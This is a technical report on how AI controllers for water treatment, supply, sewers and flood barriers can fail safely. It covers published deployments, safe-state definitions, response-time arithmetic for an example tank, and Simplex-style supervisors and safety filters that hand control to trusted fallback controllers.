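# Fail-safe and workaround design for AI controllers of water infrastructure under floods, lost maintenance and malicious interference

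## How water systems are controlled and what an AI controller does

Water infrastructure is the equipment that takes water from a river, reservoir or well, makes it fit to drink, moves it to homes, carries away sewage and rain, and holds back floods. Simple automatic rules and human operators run most of it, but in some places an AI controller now chooses pump schedules, valve positions or chemical doses. An AI controller is software that uses a model or policy learned from data to choose commands for the equipment or set-points, which are target values, such as a tank level, that a simpler controller then tries to hold.

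A town that installs an AI controller needs to know what will happen to its water if the software is wrong, if failed sensors or communication links leave the controller without data, or if someone else has taken control of it. The answer depends on the software, on how much water is in the tanks, and on what the simpler equipment underneath does when commands stop arriving or stop making sense. Direct experience is limited because AI controllers are recent and most of the recorded failures in water systems involved conventional automation.

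### The physical system

Drinking water flows from its source to a treatment works. The works adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together, and stirs the water gently so that the clumps grow. It then lets the clumps settle, filters out what remains and disinfects the water, usually with chlorine. Pumps lift the water into tanks, often on high ground, and it runs from there through pipes to customers. Because the tanks store water, a pump can stop for an hour without customers noticing.

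We can calculate how long a tank can supply water without its pump. For example, a tank with an area of 200 square metres holds 200 cubic metres of water per metre of depth. If it overflows at 5 m and must not fall below 1 m, it can store 800 cubic metres between those levels. A pump that delivers 160 cubic metres an hour raises the level by 0.8 m an hour when nobody draws water, so it fills the tank from the minimum to the overflow level in five hours.

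Dosing leaves less time to correct an error, because a wrong dose enters the water at once. Sewers pose the reverse problem, because rain determines the inflow and the pumps have to remove it. In a combined sewer, which carries rain and sewage in the same pipe, any excess floods streets or spills into a river. Dam gates and flood barriers move rarely, but each movement can have serious consequences. Automatic control is not new there either. The Maeslant storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam is closed by a computer that follows fixed rules and does not learn.

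### The layers of control

The lowest level of the control system consists of sensors, which measure water levels, flows, pressures or chlorine, and actuators, the motors and valves that carry out commands. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer on site, reads the sensors and switches the equipment. Yokogawa, the supplier, lists seven field controllers of roughly this type at one South Korean treatment plant in *STARDOM's OPC Communication with HMI/SCADA Water-K*. They have duplicate processors and power supplies, so that one can fail without halting the process. This level also includes interlocks, simple rules or devices that block or stop an action whatever the controller commands, such as a float switch that cuts the pump when the tank is nearly full.

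SCADA, the supervisory system above the PLCs, lets operators monitor and control many sites from one place. Some utilities add an optimiser above SCADA, which works over minutes and hours to find the cheapest pumping schedule, or the lowest dose, that still meets the targets. An AI controller usually replaces this optimiser. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a typical arrangement, in which sensors send readings to SCADA, the AI uses them to compute control values, and those values go back to the equipment, where they can turn a pump on or off.

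Whether the AI controller sends a set-point or switches the equipment itself strongly affects what happens if it crashes. In the example tank, the level is 3 m and the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour. If the AI controller has set a target level of 4 m and the PLC starts and stops the pump to hold it, the PLC goes on holding 4 m after a crash for as long as the pump and the level sensor work. If the AI controller instead switches the pump directly and crashes just after sending the command to run, the PLC keeps the pump running. The pump supplies 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws, so the level rises by half a metre an hour and the tank overflows after four hours. If the last command was to stop, the tank falls to its minimum level after six hours and forty minutes.

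A set-point can still be badly chosen. A level set-point of 5.5 m is above the overflow, so a PLC controlling to that level would spill water until somebody noticed, unless a limit or an interlock stopped the pump. The extra layer also doesn't help much with chemicals, because the set-point is often the dose itself, and the PLC will deliver that dose accurately whether or not it suits the water.

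### Three kinds of AI controller

One kind of AI controller pairs a learned predictor with an optimiser. The predictor uses past records to estimate tomorrow's demand or the dose that the incoming water needs, and the optimiser picks the schedule or dose to match. A demanding version is model predictive control, in which the program simulates the next stretch of time, searches for the best sequence of actions, carries out only the first, then repeats the process with fresh measurements. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, built one for a simulated sewer network that planned 30 minutes ahead in ten-minute steps. Each step took more than 1,000 seconds to compute, which is longer than the step lasts. They accepted this because they wanted a near-ideal benchmark rather than a working controller, but the delay shows why engineers are tempted to replace a slow hydraulic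 simulation with a fast learned model. One advantage of pairing a predictor with an optimiser is that engineers can check the forecasts against what later happened, separately from the optimiser.

Reinforcement learning works without an explicit plan. The program tries actions, receives a score for the outcome (lower for using expensive chemicals, for example, and much lower for cloudy water) and adjusts its policy, the mapping from measurements to actions, to favour actions that scored well. Trial and error on a live waterworks could make people ill, so developers train on a simulator, past records or a small plant whose water nobody drinks. Sacile (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, trained two standard algorithms to control the air supply in sewage treatment, using operating data from the company SUEZ and a linear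 model of the process. In tests with disturbances drawn from real energy prices and inflows, both used less energy than the baseline and kept the oxygen level stable. However, a linear model considerably simplifies the process, and it is hard to tell by inspecting a policy how it will behave in conditions that its training left out.

The third and newest kind is the language-model agent. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can read text that an ordinary controller cannot use, such as a storm warning, and turn it into a control action. Tian and colleagues had two such agents run seven pumps at two stations in a simulation of a real sewer network in eastern China. Over ten recorded storms, the agents reduced flooding and overflow by 69 to 91 per cent compared with the stations' current water-level rules, largely because the pumps started before the rain did. The predictive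 controller achieved reductions of 79 to 95 per cent, but it had unrealistically complete knowledge of the network. Before any action goes out, a final check tests whether its timing is right and whether it follows the written operating rules. If it fails, the existing water-level rules take over. The check is needed because rewording the instructions to the model changed the results even when the meaning stayed the same.

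Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterAdmin*, argue against letting a language model command pumps directly, because it may produce physically impossible actions, settle on poor solutions and respond too slowly. Its speed must depend on the set-up, as Tian and colleagues measured responses of under 50 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues propose using the language model only to forecast demand and set targets, while a separately trained optimiser controls the pumps and valves. On a standard simulated network of 97 nodes, their controller used 0.85 megawatt-hours of energy an hour, against 30 for the simulator's built-in rules. The rules were a weak baseline, exceeding the upper pressure limit 93 per cent of the time, but they broke the lower limit only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the new controller. Low pressure is the more worrying fault in a water supply, because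 a pipe that loses pressure can suck in dirty groundwater.

### K-water in South Korea

K-water, South Korea's state water company, probably has the largest deployment of AI controllers in drinking water. According to Shin (2025) in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, the first work, on chemical dosing at the Hwaseong plant, took place in 2019 and 2020. K-water finished a full pilot there in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. MakinaRocks (2026), a software company that works with K-water, reported in June 2026 that the system was operating at 44 plants.

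The AI controller covers eight treatment processes and recalculates every one to five minutes. It sets how far the inlet valves open, the rates of coagulant, chlorine and ozone, the speed of the stirrers, and the schedules for the filters and sludge collectors. For the coagulant, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by cloudiness, acidity, conductivity and temperature. A regression model then predicts the dose, and the plant delivers it without waiting for an operator. According to the lecture slides *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, the models accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in past test data for every type of water. This mainly shows that the software can reproduce the plant's past practice, and is weaker evidence of how well it would dose in a storm unlike any in the records.

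K-water reports savings of more than 4 per cent on chemicals and 5 per cent on electricity. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the Blue Dot Network, which certifies infrastructure projects, reports 14 per cent on chemicals and 10 per cent on electricity. According to the lecture slides, the chemical saving at Hwaseong is worth about 10 million won (some 7,000 dollars) a year, which is small compared with the harm one bad batch of water could do.

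It is less clear how much control the operators keep. The same slides describe a "selective" AI operation in which staff step in when necessary, whereas Blue Dot Network credits the system with removing the reliance on manual intervention during crises. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and they differ about crises, when the operators' role matters most. MakinaRocks adds that operators have had difficulty understanding the reasons for the AI's recommendations, which has limited their trust in it. K-water is therefore adding a language model to explain them, on servers cut off from the internet. This seems worthwhile, since operators who don't know why a dose has changed will find it hard to judge whether to override it. Neither K-water nor Shin describes what takes over if the AI controller stops or calculates an absurd dose. The plants may well have a fallback, but nothing about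 it appears to be public.

The system is nonetheless spreading. The Korean-language news report *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026) describes a contract announced in October 2026, six months after a first export to Ho Chi Minh City, for a Hanoi plant that can produce 300,000 cubic metres a day. The AI is to control coagulant and chlorine there too. A separate government programme for "smart" sewage works gives reason for caution about expected savings. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써*, reports from ministry figures that the programme cost more than 60 billion won and set no performance standard, and that 5 of its 17 sites used more electricity or chemicals during the project.

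### RLCore in western Canada

RLCore (also spelled RL Core), an Edmonton start-up, uses reinforcement learning on working plants. It grew out of a trial in Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000 people (The Logic, *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*). At first, the software ran a miniature plant inside the real one (University of Alberta, *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient*, 2020). All the water from the miniature plant went into the sewer, so no experiment could reach a customer (*ISL Adapt*, by the Alberta research institute Amii). The technology is now active at three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia, according to Amii's *From Research to Reality*.

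At Drayton Valley the software moved on to the town's own supply, where it changes the coagulant set-point by itself within "guardrails" that the operators manage. A second agent sets the strength and length of the pulses that clean the filters. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports 13 per cent lower chemical costs and an average response time of one hour, down from twelve. The company's newer product, RLTune, runs on top of a plant's existing controls and learns first from a year or two of past data, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Operators can take manual control at any time. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, explains why they should be able to with the example of a football match, when the operator knows that demand is about to jump but the agent doesn't.

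The guardrails are the closest thing to a published safeguard in any of these deployments. They limit how far wrong a dose can go, but a dose within them can still be wrong for that day's water. Beyond the guardrails, RLCore's public material describes relying on the operator, and it mentions no controller that takes over automatically when the agent fails or a sensor gives it a false reading. An operator may not always be available, since Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* lists staffing gaps among the pressures the project was meant to relieve. The old twelve-hour response time gives a rough idea of how long an unnoticed fault might last before someone responds.

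### Safe Smart Systems in England

Anglian Water, which supplies the east of England, has led a more cautious project with other water companies, universities and firms such as Microsoft and Airbus. It won £7.5 million in an innovation competition to take the first steps towards autonomous control of British water systems. According to Anglian Water's *Safe Smart Systems*, the plan by July 2025 was for software that alerts operators to anomalies in the network and advises them how to respond. Operators would be able to carry out some responses remotely.

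On that description, the software only advises and a person decides, so it is not quite an AI controller. If it fails, the operators can in principle work as they did before, as long as they have stayed in practice. Anglian Water first expected to finish the project in August 2025 and later moved the date to May 2026. Its project page gives no results and does not mention a fallback for the advice or the remote commands.

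Utilities have limited guidance on these matters so far. Security agencies have issued advice on AI in industrial control, but ISO 25288, an international standard for AI in drinking-water services whose development K-water has led, is still a draft. It has passed its draft ballot and should be published in 2027. The scope in BSI's *Guideline for smart drinking water service management integrating AI technology* runs from design and construction to maintenance, data security and performance evaluation. The scope does not mention fallback, but the full text may cover it.

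## What a safe state is when the water keeps moving

Anyone who writes a fallback requirement has to state the safe state it should bring the system to. On a railway, this usually means stopping the trains. Rivers, sewers and household demand do not stop when the machinery does, so a water system with its pumps off and its gates fixed keeps filling or emptying, and is safe only while it has room or water to spare.

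### The terms

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines a safe state as "a state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where the EUC (equipment under control) is the plant or machine that could do harm. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, also quotes a note to the definition that is more useful for water. According to the note, some plants have a safe state only while something keeps controlling them, for a short or an indefinite time, and a plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. A workable definition for water therefore needs a time limit: a safe state is a condition that the system can enter and stay in, for a stated time, without unacceptable harm.

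In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen distinguishes the safe state of the plant from the safe state of a device in it. A valve is in its safe state when its position helps make or keep the plant safe. Engineers therefore have to decide what is safe for the plant before they choose the valve's position, and the answer depends on what the plant is doing. For example, a closed inlet valve is safe when a tank is nearly full but dangerous when it is nearly empty.

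A fail-safe design moves the system to a safe state when a part fails. In a set of worked answers, NTNU, the Norwegian technical university, gives a shutdown valve that closes when it loses power as a passive example. A railway signal is an active one, because the red lamp that stops the traffic needs electricity. A modern aircraft that pilots can hardly fly without its computers has to be fail-operational instead, which means that its essential function continues after a failure. A sewage station with a second pump that starts when the first one breaks is also fail-operational, as long as one pump can handle the inflow.

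The term fail-secure comes from door locks. A fail-secure door stays locked in a power cut to protect what is inside, whereas a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can get out. A fail-secure valve likewise stays shut, for instance to hold back polluted water, even if somebody on the other side needs the flow.

"Hold last position" fixes only the position of the device. A valve that an electric motor turns through a screw generally stays where it is when the power fails, without a spring or battery, so this is the cheapest behaviour to obtain. Whether it is also fail-safe depends on how far open the valve was at the time. The flow can also change while the opening stays fixed. Flow under a gate grows roughly with the square root of the depth of water above the opening, so if that depth rises from 4 m to 9 m, the flow through a stationary gate increases by half.

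### How much time there is

The example tank has an area of 200 square metres, limits at 1 m and 5 m, and a pump that delivers 160 cubic metres an hour. The time until harm is the volume left before the limit, divided by the net flow towards it:

time to harm = area × distance to the limit ÷ net flow

Suppose the water level in the tank is 4 m, the pump is stuck on and the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour. The tank gains 100 cubic metres an hour and has room for 200, so it overflows in two hours. If instead the level is 2 m, the pump is off and the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank has 200 cubic metres above its minimum level and falls to that level in two hours.

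Safety engineers call this interval the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. The level keeps moving while someone or something detects the fault, decides what to do and acts. By the end of those three steps it has moved by their total duration multiplied by the net flow and divided by the area. That distance has to be smaller than the distance to the limit, and rearranging gives the rule:

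detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

If an alarm takes 10 minutes to reach an operator at home, who needs 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and 50 to drive to the site and switch off the pump, the response takes 80 minutes, which fits within two hours. But EEMUA adds that the response should be fast enough in the worst case, and for an overflow the worst case is a night when nobody draws water. The full 160 cubic metres an hour then goes into the tank, which overflows after 75 minutes, five minutes before the operator switches off the pump.

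In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) describes and questions the common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden reads the half as a judgement about how cautious to be, though it does leave some room for a late alarm or a flooded road.

The time available for a response can also be shorter than it seems. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, counts it from the moment the process reaches the trip point, the reading at which the protection acts. If the tank's high-level alarm sounds at 4.8 m, only 40 cubic metres of room remain, or 15 minutes at the full pump rate. A float switch wired to the pump can easily act in that time, but an operator who lives 50 minutes away can't get there. To cover the worst case for detection, Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* adds the interval between diagnostic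 tests to the time needed, since a fault may begin just after a test has passed.

This arithmetic matters particularly for AI controllers, because one that optimises electricity costs will tend to let the tank run low before the cheap hours and fill it to the brim during them. A failure when the level is near either limit leaves less time to respond than the average level would suggest. Working backwards from the response time gives the range within which the controller should keep the level. With an 80-minute response and a peak demand of 150 cubic metres an hour, the level could fall by 1 m before anyone acts, so the controller should keep it above 2 m. The level could also rise by 1.07 m in that time, so it should stay below about 3.9 m. A utility that relies on an operator driving to the site therefore gives up half of the tank's usable storage, and with it much of what the optimiser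 was supposed to save. Float switches that stop and start the pump within a minute would recover nearly all of that storage. The same calculation underlies the thresholds at which a supervisor hands over to a fallback controller.

### Open, closed or where it was

A tank inlet valve that fails open eventually makes the tank overflow. When the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour, this wastes 100 an hour and may flood the neighbours. A valve that fails closed eventually leaves the town without tap water, water for firefighting or pressure in the pipes. Failing open is therefore the better default, provided an overflow pipe can carry the pump's full output somewhere harmless, and the valve can then stay open for days. Holding the last position is harder to judge. If the valve sticks where it lets through 80 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 100, a tank at 3 m takes 20 hours to reach its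 minimum level, and a fall that slow could easily go unnoticed overnight.

The choice reverses if the incoming water is contaminated. Closing the valve then protects everybody until the clean water runs out, which takes ten hours from a level of 4 m at a demand of 60. The pump also has to stop, or it will push against the closed valve until something breaks.

A sewage pump has no safe position. If it stops, the well beneath it fills and sewage backs up into the lowest basements or spills into the river. If it runs without a break, it empties the well, runs dry and may damage itself, so that a fault that would have lasted minutes takes days to repair. With the pump stopped, a well with 20 cubic metres to spare fills in half an hour at an ordinary inflow of 40 cubic metres an hour, and in five minutes at a storm inflow of 240. Such a plant is safe only while something controls it, as in the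 note to IEC 61508. The control can be as simple as one float that starts the pump when the well is high and another that stops it when the well is low. The water-level rules that took over from the language-model agents in Tian and colleagues' simulated sewer network do the same job.

If a chlorine doser loses its sensor, stopping it sends undisinfected water to customers, and running it at full rate gives the nearest customers far too much chlorine. For a few hours, the sensible choice is to hold the last dose per litre rather than the last hourly rate. If a works treats 160 cubic metres an hour and the doser adds 160 grams of chlorine an hour, each litre gets 1 milligram. If the flow drops to 40 cubic metres an hour and the doser still adds 160 grams an hour, each litre gets 4 milligrams. An interlock should stop the doser when the water stops.

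A chlorine sensor that drifts slowly towards zero causes a further problem, because the controller raises the dose to replace chlorine that only seems to be missing. By the time anyone notices, the latest dose is too high to keep, and it is better to return to the average from before the drift began. Staff can then test samples by hand and, if they cannot confirm the dose, shut the works and supply the town from the tank. The held dose is therefore an intermediate safe state, and supply from the tank is the next.

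The safest position for a dam gate that loses power depends on how fast the lake is filling. If the gate sticks in a dry month, with 1 cubic metre a second more coming in than going out, a lake of 2 square kilometres whose surface is 1.8 m below the top of the dam would take about six weeks to reach the top. In a flood with an excess of 200 cubic metres a second, it would take five hours. Water would then pour over the dam and, if the dam is made of earth, might wash it away. A gate that opened by itself whenever the power failed would prevent this, but on an ordinary day it would send a sudden wave towards anyone fishing or swimming below and drain a lake that people may drink from. Holding the last position is the least bad default on most days. In a flood, someone then has to open the gate by other means within a few hours, unless the dam has a spillway that needs no power.

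### The Eastern Scheldt barrier

The Eastern Scheldt storm barrier, in the south-west of the Netherlands, has 62 steel gates that normally stand open to let the tide through. If they held that position in a storm, the land behind them would be unprotected. *Modelling a probabilistic safety management system for the Eastern-Scheldt storm-surge barrier* (Willems and Webbers, 2003) describes two layers of control. A computer model forecasts the water level and recommends closing the gates if the forecast exceeds 3.0 m above the Dutch datum, which is roughly mean sea level. People judge this advice and carry out the closure. If the water at the barrier reaches 3.0 m, all 62 gates close automatically.

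The emergency closure still exists. *Eastern Scheldt Barrier*, a current page from Rijkswaterstaat, the national water authority that runs the barrier, lists an automated emergency system that "has never been needed". Rijkswaterstaat's *Precision work on the Eastern Scheldt Barrier* (November 2025) also describes a closure that staff start by hand, with the emergency system as backup. It is less certain that the trigger is still 3.0 m, since both pages mention 3 m only as a forecast level. *Rol van stormvloedkering voor lange termijn veiligheid en functiebehoud van Oosterschelde* (2012) defines a separate alarm level for the emergency system, measured at a gauge on the seaward side.

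The automatic rule protects less well than staff do. Staff get 16 to 24 hours' notice, according to Rijkswaterstaat. *De effecten van zeespiegelstijging en zandhonger op OS* explains that they time the closure so that the water inside settles at about 1 m above the datum. The emergency system starts closing the gates only when the sea is already high. Witteveen+Bos, a Dutch engineering firm, warns that high levels can then occur inside the estuary too. Closing all the gates takes about 75 minutes, and if the sea is rising by 0.4 m an hour, it rises another half a metre in that time.

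*Safety standards for storm surge barriers* (De Bruijn, 2025) lists the failure probabilities that Dutch flood software uses for the barrier. The chance that all 62 gates stay open when they should close is about 1 in 49,000 with staff present and 1 in 1,300 without, when presumably only the emergency system is left. These are model inputs that no storm has tested. If they are roughly right, the staff make total failure about 37 times less likely, and the automatic rule is still a respectable backup on its own.

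All of this is conventional automation, but the arrangement would also suit an AI controller that replaced the forecasting model or even the staff. The emergency rule acts on the measured water level, not the forecast, so a forecast error cannot disable it. The computer that closes the nearby Maeslant barrier acts on a prediction instead, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*.

A barrier with a river behind it can stay closed safely only for a limited time. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), an official review of the Dutch outer flood defences, names the Maeslant barrier and the Haringvliet sluices among those where river water builds up if the gates fail to reopen. Suppose a river brings 1,000 cubic metres a second into a closed basin of 50 square kilometres. The level rises by 7.2 cm an hour, so a margin of 1 m lasts just under 14 hours. The gates can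 stay closed through one high tide but not two, so the operators have to open them at the low tide in between. Opening at the wrong moment can also do damage. At the Eastern Scheldt, operators wait until the water is about equally high on both sides, because a strong current could tear up the sea bed protection.

Dutch law limits the chance that certain storm barriers fail to close when needed, but not the chance that they fail to reopen. The same review points out that a failure to reopen can affect the risk of flooding behind the barriers, and it recommends measurable requirements for reopening wherever it matters.

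### When the harms fall on different people

Arguably, no single safe state exists in these cases, and the term hides a choice about whom to protect. Opening a dam gate in a flood may save the dam but swamp the farms just below, while keeping it shut may spare the farms but flood the houses around the lake. An overflowing tank affects its neighbours, while an empty one affects the whole town. The engineer who sets the default position has chosen between these groups, perhaps without noticing. Reinforcement learning can make the choice even harder to see by placing it in the weights of the score that the program learns from.

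Somebody does have to choose, as the objection says, but the choice need not be arbitrary or hidden. A utility and the authorities around it can rank the harms beforehand, for example with deaths first, then illness, flooded homes, pollution and finally wasted water. They can then make the safe state depend on conditions that simple instruments measure. The dam gate could hold its position while the lake is below a marked level and, once the lake rises above that level, open in steps after a siren sounds.

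The Dutch have built a similar ranking into the dykes near Ramspol. According to Rijkswaterstaat's review, the builders deliberately made one dyke lower than it could have been, so that in a flood the water spills onto the Kampereiland polder and relieves the defences of the town of Kampen. Anyone can see that the polder is meant to flood before the town, although the law does not formally require the overflow. At the Eastern Scheldt, the ranking is a numerical limit. De Bruijn reports that the authorities responsible for the barrier and for the dykes have agreed that imperfect operation of the barrier may raise the water levels used to judge the dykes by at most 10 cm.

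A ranking by severity cannot settle a choice between fifty homes upstream and fifty similar homes downstream. An elected body should make that political decision and publish it before a flood, since nobody will have time during one. Each condition also depends on an instrument that may fail, so it is wise to keep conditions few and to give each device one default for when the instrument is lost. The best default is usually the position whose harm is mildest or slowest to arrive, since it gives someone the most time to reach the site. For the example tank, that means an open valve and a clear overflow pipe.

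## Handing control from a learned controller to a trusted one

A float switch can stop a pump before the tank overflows, but it cannot run the town's supply for the rest of the night. If the AI controller has failed, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over that job. The supervisor, the component that checks the AI controller, decides when to switch. Switching too late lets the tank overflow or run dry, while switching too early means the utility seldom uses the AI controller it paid for.

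### The Simplex architecture

Many designs for this handover descend from the Simplex architecture, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. It did not originally involve machine learning. According to *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), its purpose was to let engineers change control software safely while the system was running. The proven software stayed ready to take over in case the new software contained a mistake.

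Lui Sha turned this into a general principle in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Foo, in slides of the same title about Sha's paper, adds that reliability comes mainly from a simple, dependable core and less from building several different versions.

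Sorting a list is an easy example. A fast program that nobody has proved correct sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list again. Controlling a pump is harder because nobody can undo a tank overflow, so the check has to happen while the fallback controller still has time to prevent one.

This is why the architecture needs a set of recoverable states as well as two controllers and a supervisor. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from it, can keep the system within its limits under any outside conditions within stated bounds. A state can be safe without being recoverable. A tank at 4.9 m with its pump running is safe, since nothing has overflowed yet, but it has room for only 20 cubic metres, which the pump fills in seven and a half minutes if nobody draws water. If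 the pump takes longer than that to stop, the state is not recoverable, although the same level would be harmless with the pump already off.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the control cycle in a current version of this handover. The AI controller proposes a command. The supervisor predicts the state the command would lead to and tests whether the fallback controller could recover from it. If it could, the command goes to the equipment. If not, the fallback controller takes over at once. It can recover however bad the rejected command was, because the system's current state passed the same test one cycle earlier.

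This design appeals to utilities because they don't have to prove anything about the AI controller, only about the fallback, the supervisor and the physics of the tank, which are all much simpler. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not offer the same functions, so a fallback for a pump can ignore electricity prices. Tian and colleagues used a similar arrangement for language-model agents in a simulated sewer network, with the stations' old water-level rules as the fallback. However, their check compared each action with written operating rules instead of a calculated set of recoverable states.

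### Thresholds for the example tank

For one tank and one pump, the recoverable states come down to two levels. The example tank, which has to stay between 1 m and 5 m, rises by at most 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8 m an hour. Suppose that detecting a problem and stopping the pump takes up to 15 minutes, because readings arrive every ten minutes and the pump needs another five to stop. The level can rise by 0.2 m in that time. If the sensor can also be wrong by 0.1 m, the supervisor must act by a reading of

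5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 4.7 m

On the low side, let the highest demand be 120 cubic metres an hour and let the pump take 30 minutes to restart. With the pump off, the level falls by 0.6 m an hour, or 0.3 m before the water starts to flow again. The supervisor must therefore act by

1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4 m

Once the pump is running, it delivers 40 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws, so the level recovers. The AI controller can vary the level freely within the 3.3 m between the thresholds, compared with 1.9 m when the utility relied on an operator who needed 80 minutes to respond. A float switch at 4.9 m can stay in case the supervisor fails.

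The lower guarantee does not hold during a fire. If hydrants raise the total demand to 200 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by half a metre during the restart, so a tank at 1.4 m drops to 0.9 m before the pump comes on. The pump delivers at most 160 cubic metres an hour, which is 40 less than the demand, so the level then keeps falling by 0.2 m an hour. No threshold can hold the level indefinitely, because the fallback controller uses the same pump as the AI controller.

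The guarantee must therefore state that acting by the time the level falls to 1.4 m keeps the tank above its minimum only if demand stays at or below 120 cubic metres an hour. For larger demands, the utility can guarantee the minimum for a limited time. In a three-hour fire at 200 cubic metres an hour, the level drops by 0.5 m during the restart and by another 0.5 m over the remaining two and a half hours. Covering such a fire, with an allowance for sensor error, raises the threshold to 2.1 m. The extra 0.7 m is 140 cubic metres of water that the AI controller may no longer use to save electricity. This seems reasonable for a town that fights fires from the tank, but the utility should make the choice knowingly.

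The thresholds can vary during the day. Bends in a delivery robot's path make recovery harder, so Jäger and colleagues calculated the recoverable states separately for different degrees of bend. While the robot drives, their supervisor accepts only states that are recoverable for every bend the robot could meet before the recovery is complete. A tank's thresholds could similarly be calculated for different bands of demand. If night-time demand never exceeded 40 cubic metres an hour, the lower threshold could drop to 1.2 m at night, unless the tank has to supply hydrants, since fires also start at night.

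### Margins for an imperfect model

These calculations rely on a model of the equipment, and Jäger and colleagues' experiments suggest how much an error in that model can matter. Their robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. To imitate a fault, they reversed the main controller's steering commands and left the supervisor to correct the robot's course. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety calculation, predicting one control step ahead, or a twentieth of a second, was enough to keep the robot within the limit. Over 4,000 runs, it never strayed further than 0.98 m from the path.

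The same one-step prediction let the real robot stray by as much as 11.4 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting ten steps ahead prevented the violations when the robot had one fallback controller, but not always when it switched between two. Predicting fifteen steps ahead kept it within 0.69 m in every test. The supervisor, now predicting twelve steps ahead, then guarded a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallback took over only briefly, about once per run.

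A water tank responds much more slowly than a robot and its physics is simpler, so the errors should be smaller. But a valve may close more slowly than specified, and a reading may arrive late over a poor radio link. The team found the right margin by testing on the real machine. A utility should likewise time the 15-minute stop and the 30-minute restart on site, preferably more than once, and base its thresholds on the slowest result.

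### Correcting individual commands

A safety filter leaves the AI controller in charge and changes only the commands that would do harm, whereas switching removes the AI controller from control entirely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the ideal, or least restrictive, filter. This filter overrides a command if and only if the command would immediately take the system out of the largest set of states in which some choice of commands can keep it safe forever. That set can be larger than the recoverable set in a Simplex design, which depends on what one particular fallback controller can do.

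Suppose the example tank has a variable-speed pump, each command lasts half an hour and the sensor reads 4.7 m. The true level may be 4.8 m, which would leave room for 40 cubic metres. If the AI controller commands 160 cubic metres an hour, the pump will deliver 80 cubic metres in that half-hour. A filter can cut the command to 80 cubic metres an hour, the highest rate that cannot overflow the tank even if nobody draws water. A switching supervisor with its threshold at 4.7 m would instead hand the pump to the fallback controller.

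Filters also suit chemical dosing, where switching to the trusted controller after a measurement crosses a threshold tends to be too late, so the check has to apply to the command itself. RLCore's guardrails at Drayton Valley are a crude filter of this kind.

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching, for reasons that only partly apply to water systems. A filter generally has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and the solver may not finish in time. This is a serious problem for a robot that needs a command every twentieth of a second, but a pump controller has minutes. Jäger and colleagues also warn that the solver may find no acceptable command. This can happen in a waterworks during a long fire, when firefighting draws 200 cubic metres an hour and no pump setting keeps the tank above its minimum level. The filter then needs a default, which for this tank is to run the pump at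 full speed and raise an alarm.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a safety filter that is also learned. One of its tests uses a standard model of four connected tanks with limits on their levels, but the only task is to hold the levels steady. Simplex was meant to remove the need for a safety proof of the AI controller. A learned filter would need that kind of proof itself, so it offers little to a water utility unless the proof is easier to obtain for the filter than for the AI controller.

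### The Aalborg policy supervisor

The most thorough trial of a filter on a water network took place in a laboratory at Aalborg University in Denmark. Ledesma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, used reinforcement learning to control a pumping station that feeds a small network with a raised tank. Between the learning program and the pump sits what Ledesma calls a policy supervisor. Before each command goes out, it predicts the next level with a deliberately simple model:

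next level = present level + (commanded flow − average demand) × time step ÷ area

If the predicted level is within the limits, the pump follows the command. Otherwise, the supervisor calculates and sends a command that brings the predicted level back within them. The program keeps learning during operation, so it can start with a poor policy. Ledesma assumes that the pump is always strong enough to correct the level within one step. In the example tank, a 30-minute restart or a large fire would break that assumption.

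In the laboratory test of this first version, the program learned to hold the level near its target, and the supervisor caught many bad commands while it learned. But for a while the level hovered at the lower limit as the supervisor repeatedly intervened and withdrew, and eventually the level crossed the limit. Ledesma attributes this to the simple model, which did not describe the laboratory accurately.

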